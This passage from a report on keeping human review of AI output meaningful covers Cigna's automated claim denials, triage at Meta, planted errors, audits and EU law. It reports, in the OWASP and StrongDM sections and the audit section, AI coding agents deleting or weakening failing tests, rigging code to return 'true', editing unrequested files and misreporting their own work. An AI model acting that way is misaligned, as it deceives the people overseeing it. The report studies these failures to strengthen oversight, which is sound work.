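Other signals have weakened too, including a programmer's record of writing good code. A note that an AI has already checked the document may be a poor replacement. Fahn and Li point to evidence that people check less carefully when they know an algorithm has already done so. If the author and the reviewer both rely on the same automated check, the human review may add very little.

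Employers tend to reward what they can see, according to Fahn and Li, and a finished report is much easier to see than an error that someone removed. When polished work was hard to produce, an employer who rewarded it also rewarded some of the care behind it. Polish is no longer a sign of that care, so workers have even less incentive to check.

### Claim denials in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica described an extreme case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses that justified a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial, and one of the company's doctors approved the software's decision by signing the denial.

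According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

Several causes of routine approval came together at Cigna. The volume of cases was enormous, and doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many they had cleared. Feedback was scarce, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Patients, not the doctors or the company, paid for wrong denials. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per claim, a sum few people will fight over for long.

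Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test, which had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna rejects this account. It says that the process uses simple code-matching software, not AI, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims (Cigna, 2023). It also says that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that doctors have no incentive to deny claims. The review takes place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and a medical practice can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that,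 by Cigna's account, a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

The 94% figure doesn't resolve the issue ProPublica raised. The dispute is about the claims the software marks for denial, not the valid claims it pays quickly, and neither side has published the share of those marked for denial that were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a congressional committee saw the high rate of successful appeals as a sign that patients were paying for care Cigna should have covered. That is a reasonable worry, but as in content moderation, the success rate of appeals doesn't measure the error rate of all decisions.

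Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The first important ruling was the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the software. The judge rejected the idea that the plan's plain language allows an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also wrote that, if the allegations are true, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

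At this stage of a case, a judge generally has to assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna submitted a sworn statement that the system had not processed their bills. The patients called the statement speculative but offered no evidence against it.

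In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It gave no figure of its own. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with a trial scheduled for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

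### When fast approval is justified

Fast approval isn't always a failure. A check is worth making only if it prevents more harm than it costs:

$$e \times H \times m \times L > c$$

Here $e$ is the AI's error rate, $H$ is the reviewer's catch rate, $m$ is the share of errors that no later check would stop, $L$ is the harm done by an error that gets through, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes a reviewer five minutes and costs $5. The AI is wrong on 1% of items, and the reviewer catches half of these errors. If there are no later checks, reviewing is worthwhile only when an error does more than $1,000 of damage. If later checks would stop 80% of the errors, the threshold rises to $5,000. Errors in most product descriptions do far less damage than either amount, while a missed bleed on a brain scan does far more. Skipping the check also avoids false objections, which can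 outweigh the benefit of reviewing when errors are rare.

Fast approval therefore makes sense when the AI rarely errs, missed errors do little harm and other checks exist. Small code changes often meet the last two conditions, because automated tests run on them and developers can quickly undo a change that causes trouble. Fast approval suits them better than it suits a medical note, which may guide treatment for years before anyone checks it again.

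Each condition is easier to assume than to confirm. The error rate has to be measured rather than inferred from reviewers' reports, since reviewers who approve everything will report very few errors. Later checks count only if they catch errors that earlier ones miss, as a second radiologist can by reading the image independently. The estimate of harm has to include people outside the organization, or the calculation will favour whoever makes it.

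Cigna's history illustrates this last point. Before PxDx, it often paid small claims without review, because a review could cost more than the claim. Fast approval was easiest to defend then, because Cigna or its clients paid for any mistake. With PxDx, the sums were still small, but the patient could now have to pay for a mistake. The later check was an appeal by the patient, and Cigna expected 95% of patients not to appeal.

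If a quick approval is justified, it may not need a person. At Meta, software approves many low-risk code changes without a human reviewer, so nobody has to claim to have read them. Cigna's denial letters, by contrast, carried a doctor's signature, so patients had reason to think a doctor had considered their case.

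## How organizations can keep human checking real

An organization whose reviewers can't keep up with its AI has to decide whether people should still check everything. Software developers disagree about this most openly. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, tells organizations in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* to have a developer review and approve every AI-assisted change. StrongDM, a company that makes security software, set the opposite rule for its AI team: "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

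### Should a person check every change?

OWASP doesn't accept an AI reviewer's approval in place of a person's. Its main reason is that an AI tool can't be held responsible for a security hole, so a named developer should be. According to its guidance, AI agents also often edit files that nobody asked them to touch, such as build settings that run automatically with wide access to a company's systems. They also get around failing tests by deleting them or making them check less. Software can flag a deleted test, but a person has to decide whether the test was obsolete or the agent deleted it only because it was failing.

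Newman and colleagues count Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, on the same side, but the *General Resolution* (2026) its members adopted in August is less demanding. Under it, Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, and doesn't require a second person to look at it. Members also voted on a ban on AI-assisted contributions, which 144 ranked above "none of the above" and 257 ranked below it. Supporters of the ban argued that AI-written submissions wear out the volunteers who review them, and that newcomers who depend on AI don't learn enough to replace those volunteers.

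StrongDM's chief technology officer explains the company's reasons in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). McCarthy writes that since late 2024, AI models on long coding tasks have tended to build on correct work instead of piling up errors. Ordinary tests were still not enough because the agents cheated. For example, an agent could pass a narrow test by making the code always return "true".

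The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often stores them outside the code so an agent can't rewrite them to suit its work. An AI judges what share of the test runs would satisfy the user. The team also built copies of services such as Slack and Google Drive, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour. According to StrongDM, people still specify what the software should do and correct the system as a whole.

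There is a good argument for testing what software does instead of reading its code. In the company code that Yang and colleagues used to test AI reviewers, most bugs weren't visible in the changed lines. But scenarios cover only the situations that someone thought of, and attackers look for situations that no one did. The AI judge may also miss the same problems as the coding agent. McCarthy gives no defect rates, so his account shows that a company can use this approach but not how well it works. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

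A rule that people review everything has a different weakness, because reviewers can approve work without reading it. At the company that set out to double its output, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents outpace the people overseeing them, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before a serious error gets through. Universal review makes sense where reviewers have time to read everything. Elsewhere, the rule hides which items someone read, and an organization won't audit unread work that is recorded as reviewed.

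### Which measures researchers have tested

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. It recommends combining several measures, including some that still work when the reviewer is tired. Most of these measures are untested proposals. They include regular work without AI, for which the evidence from endoscopy and aviation is weak. The table covers the other main options.

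| Measure | Evidence from work with AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triage by risk | Trials in breast screening, company records at Meta | Errors in items that get little or no human review |
| Limits on volume | None here, borrowed from baggage screening | Less output, or more unread items |
| Paid time for review | Indirect | Wages |
| Tests and explanations from authors | Company records at Meta, without random assignment | Authors' time |
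| Tools that point to risky parts | A small experiment with translators, a benchmark at Meta | Less attention to everything else |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with mixed results | Most of the time that AI saves |
| Giving reasons | A related experiment with crowdworkers | Time, and fewer objections if only these need a reason |
| Planted errors | Researchers have used them to measure reviewers, but not tested them as a remedy | Time spent on fake errors, and surveillance |
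| Random audits | In use for measurement, not tested as a remedy | Many hours of reading to find few errors |

### Triage by risk

Triage has the best evidence, from the breast screening trials. It can also save the most time, because reviewers give low-risk items less attention or none.

Meta's version for code works as a series of filters. Software first excludes sensitive changes, such as edits to code covered by financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause a serious failure. A language model also reviews the code, and it must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 and place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code. A change that fails any filter goes to a person.

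The risk threshold is stricter for code that people write. By default, only the safest 5% of their changes qualify to skip human review, compared with 20% for most AI sources and 50% for AI sources with a good record. The gap is less surprising given that many of the AI sources do narrow, repetitive jobs such as clearing out dead code. Each of these jobs must go 60 days without causing a serious failure before it can skip human review.

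The system has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed were reverted one-third as often as other changes, and that serious failures were one-fiftieth as common.

These ratios are weak evidence of whether automated review is as good as human review, because the system sent the safest changes to automated review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of the changes that cause failures. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to cause a failure as an unflagged one. Sorting alone would produce that gap, even if every change got the same review.

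According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined every serious failure and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. That is reassuring, but the experts were judging their own company's system after the fact. Meta could learn more by also sending a random sample of low-risk changes to human reviewers and counting the problems they find.

Organizations need to recheck their triage whenever they change the threshold. Meta relaxed one of its limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. A clean record for the safest 25% is weak evidence about the added changes, which the company's model rates as riskier.

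### Fewer items, more time

Limiting the number of items each reviewer checks protects the time for each one. In the earlier example of five reviewers and 600 items, a limit of 40 items per reviewer keeps each check at 15 minutes but leaves 400 items unchecked. The organization can let them wait, release them marked as unread, or have the AI produce less. If it doesn't choose, reviewers will probably come under pressure to ignore the limit.

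EU aviation security rules normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of viewing a continuous flow of X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes on something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar breaks and rotations for people who oversee AI. No study in this report tested them on such reviewers, and the right interval probably differs for someone who reads contracts.

Organizations can also limit the source of AI output. Meta caps the number of changes that one kind of AI source can merge without human review at 10 to 2,000 a day, depending on the source's record. The cap is meant to stop a single source from flooding the system, so it protects the code more than the reviewers.

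Some reviewers need fewer interruptions. AI agents that ask permission for every step cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that agents finish a whole unit of work before presenting it, and that organizations reserve approvals for actions that need human judgment. The drawback is that an early mistake may spread through the rest of the work before anyone checks it.

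Limits do little good if employers treat reviewing as something people fit in around their real job. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 42% of developers said they felt pressure to speed up reviews more often than before AI-written code, and 13% said they felt it less often. One interviewee complained that managers didn't allow for review time in their expectations of AI's speed. Another said of developers who submit code, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Newman and colleagues recommend that companies count reviewing in performance evaluations.

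The evidence that more time leads to better checking is limited. In the crowdworker experiment by Beck and colleagues, time and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in the raw data. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, slower participants were more accurate. They caught more errors but also raised more false objections. Participants chose their own pace, so the result can't show what happens when an employer gives the same people more time.

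Paying for more review time is expensive. The median developer in Newman and colleagues' survey reviewed code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Going from 8 hours to 16 would take another fifth of a 40-hour week, and the company would have to subtract those hours from the time AI saves. Paying translators by the hour instead of by the word would at least stop penalizing careful reading, although none of the translation studies tested this.

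### Tests and explanations from the author

Reviewers spend much of their time working out what a piece of work is for and whether anyone has checked it. The author can answer both questions more easily, and reviewers at the company in Newman and colleagues' survey gave their highest rankings to measures that have the author do so.

Tests help only if they are independent of the work. OWASP and StrongDM agree on this, though they disagree about human review. OWASP warns that tests written by the same agent as the code provide no independent assurance, and StrongDM moved its test scenarios out of the code for much the same reason. A company can have a different person write the important tests, or at least have someone review every test that an agent deletes or weakens. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 40% of developers said that pull requests lacked evidence of adequate testing at least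 half the time. The share who said this had become more common since AI-written code arrived equaled the share who said it had become less common, so AI may have added tests without adding much assurance. Some interviewees said that AI-written tests could be empty.

Explanations have a similar problem, because an author can have AI write them too. A fluent account of a change may describe what the agent planned rather than what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of its actions.

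Meta has software that scores how far code departs from the author's intent. The model that describes the finished code isn't given the author's conversation with the coding agent, so it can't simply repeat the plan. Developers approved 101 of the 112 summaries of their intent that they rated, but nobody has shown that reviewers catch more errors with the score.

The simplest way for a reviewer to test an explanation is to ask the author a question in person. This takes time for both of them, but it can reveal that the author can't say why a line is there.

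### Tools that point to risky parts

Software can also highlight the passages most likely to be wrong. The best evidence that this helps is Sarti's small experiment, in which translators who saw highlights corrected more of the planted errors than those who didn't.

A tool at Meta called Spotlight does something similar for code. One AI pass flags passages that may be risky, another discards weak suggestions, and the reviewer sees the top few. Maddila and colleagues tested it on 208 code changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. At least one of Spotlight's top five passages matched the location of the problem in 9.8% of the changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer.

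Someone who read only the highlighted passages would therefore have missed the known problem in about nine changes out of ten. Some of the other highlights may have marked real problems that the original reviewers overlooked, so the tool could be better than this figure suggests. It also ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models find many more bugs. But a tool that catches few problems can do harm if people assume that passages without highlights are safe, as radiologists seem to do when software marks nothing.

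Highlights are safest when reviewers use them as a starting point. A company could show them only after the reviewer has read the whole item once, but the highlights would then save less time.

### Judging first and giving reasons

For a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer can record an answer before seeing the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from influencing the reviewer's first judgment, and it leaves a record of what the reviewer would have decided alone. Judging first gave radiologists little protection in the Milan experiment but helped more in Kunar's laboratory search task.

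Reviewers who judge an item before seeing the AI's output have to do the whole job, which gives up most of the time that AI could save. This method also doesn't suit long drafts, since a doctor who has already written a reply no longer needs the AI's version. An organization could use it on a random one in twenty items, mainly to learn how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's output, and in which direction. Reviewers may dislike even that. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

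Organizations can also require reviewers to justify their decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" when the stakes are high. None of the studies here tested written reasons, but in Beck and colleagues' experiment, having to enter a corrected figure made people reject fewer figures. The researchers had predicted this from survey research, where people learn to give answers that spare them follow-up questions.

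In many workplaces, reviewers have to explain a rejection but can approve an item with a click. If an organization wants reasons, it should ask for them in both cases. At one minute each, writing reasons for 200 items would take more than three hours. Writing them for a random tenth would take 20 minutes, and reviewers would not know in advance which decisions they had to defend. They could still paste in a stock phrase or have AI write the reasons, so somebody has to read at least a few of them.

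### Planted errors

Airports keep baggage screeners alert and measure their performance by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, the software discloses the fake weapon and whether the screener caught it. Reviewers of AI output rarely find out so quickly what they missed.

Researchers have already planted errors in AI output: the missing "no" in the machine translation and the wrong advice in the replies to patients. These experiments measured how many errors people caught, but did not test whether regularly planting errors makes people better at catching real ones.

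Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.14$$

If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If another reviewer catches 35, the difference could easily be chance. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many planted errors. A reviewer who checks 100 items a week, one of them planted, would need almost a year to see even 50. A team of ten would see 50 in five weeks, so the method works better for measuring teams than individuals.

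The catch rate also depends on which errors the organization plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most swapped digits but missed most errors that required an understanding of the rules. A company that plants only typos will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. It should plant copies of mistakes its AI has made, and include some difficult but correct items to measure how often reviewers wrongly object.

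Planted errors might improve checking by making errors more common. If 1,000 items contain 10 real errors, an organization would have to plant 100 more to bring the error rate to one in ten. If reviewers missed errors at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, they would then miss 16% of the real errors instead of 30%, or 1.6 instead of 3. That is a lot of planted errors to catch 1.4 more real ones, though it could be justified when the errors are missed cancers.

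Software has to remove the planted errors after the reviewer's decision so that they never reach anyone else. This is easy for an X-ray image and harder for a medical note that several people may open. Planted errors can also damage trust. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest treating a missed error as a signal that someone needs a break, a different task or more training. If missed errors affect pay instead, reviewers have a reason to learn what planted errors look like and to warn each other.

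The same objection applies to other ways of monitoring reviewers, such as tracking whether their approvals get faster as the work gets harder. This takes little effort because the software already records the times, but reviewers who know that quick approvals look bad can leave the window open for another minute before approving.

### Random audits of unreviewed items

Organizations can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in the items they review. To find errors in the items that triage lets skip review, someone has to read a random sample of those items.

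Suppose an auditor reads 300 unreviewed items and finds no error. If 1% of all such items were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

An error rate of 1% or more would have produced this result at most 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 1%. When an audit finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. If the auditor had found one error, the limit would be about 1.6%.

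An error rate below 1% could still mean up to 1,000 errors among 100,000 unreviewed items. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need to check 3,000 items and find no errors, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each. Audits are impractically slow for very rare errors. If one in 4,300 mammograms tagged normal shows cancer, as in the German control group, an auditor would need to read nearly 13,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer.

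The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 60%, as in the example with planted errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.7% instead of 1%, so it is worth planting a few errors in the audit sample too. The sample has to be random, because an auditor who picks out suspicious-looking items will learn little about the rest. The auditor also shouldn't see the AI's verdict or risk score before judging an item.

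Auditors of AI agents can also compare an agent's summary of what it did with the log of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues propose this check because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work. Software does part of the checking, so it depends less on a reader who may be tired.

Mitchell and colleagues also give a more speculative reason to audit. If a company trains its AI on reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve any output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the AI may learn to produce more output like that. An audit that doesn't rely on those approvals could show whether quality is falling while the approval rate rises.

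### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include tools for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and the software in many medical devices. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

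Article 26 also requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

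Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not generally require a person to check every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where, with some exemptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also sets no minimum review time per item or minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision.

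A provider can respond to the duty on automation bias by putting a warning on the screen. But the warning won't help when reviewers skip checks because they lack the time or incentive to do them.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, a company can't avoid this rule just by having an employee sign each decision. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The British test of "meaningful human involvement" is similar.

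In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule on automated decisions may therefore still apply when a bank employee has the final say but nearly always follows the score.

Neither law prescribes how to prove that the checking is real. Records of how long reviewers spend on each item, how often they overrule the AI, and how many planted errors they catch would be better evidence than an approval rate, which isn't proof for the reasons given at the start. Most code review and translation falls outside both laws, so companies doing that work mostly have to set their own standard.

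### Responsible but unable to refuse

Accountability can make people check carefully if they are free to say no. A Debian contributor decides what to submit and when, so it is fair to hold them responsible for it. A content moderator or an insurer's doctor has much less control over what arrives in their queue.

Suppose a reviewer has to sign 60 items in an eight-hour day and a proper check takes 15 minutes. The reviewer has time to check 32 properly and has to sign the other 28 without a proper check. If one of those 28 causes harm, the record will show that a person approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer takes the blame for a failure caused mostly by whoever set the quota.

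Reviewers can lack real authority even when they have enough time. A reviewer may be allowed to reject an item but know that a rejection delays a launch, annoys a colleague or lowers their own output figures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the review. The second rule conflicts with the popular idea that authors can review their own AI-written work. Self-review is useful preparation but a poor final check when the author wants the work to go out.

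Managers can test whether reviewers have real authority by looking at what happened the last few times a reviewer rejected an item. If the item usually went out anyway, or the reviewer had to make up the lost time, the authority to reject is only formal.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they have not read an item. Most systems offer only approval and rejection, so a reviewer who runs out of time has to pick one. A third option, "not reviewed", would let the reviewer in the example sign 32 items and leave 28 unsigned. The organization would then have to decide openly whether to release those 28, and it would know which ones to audit.
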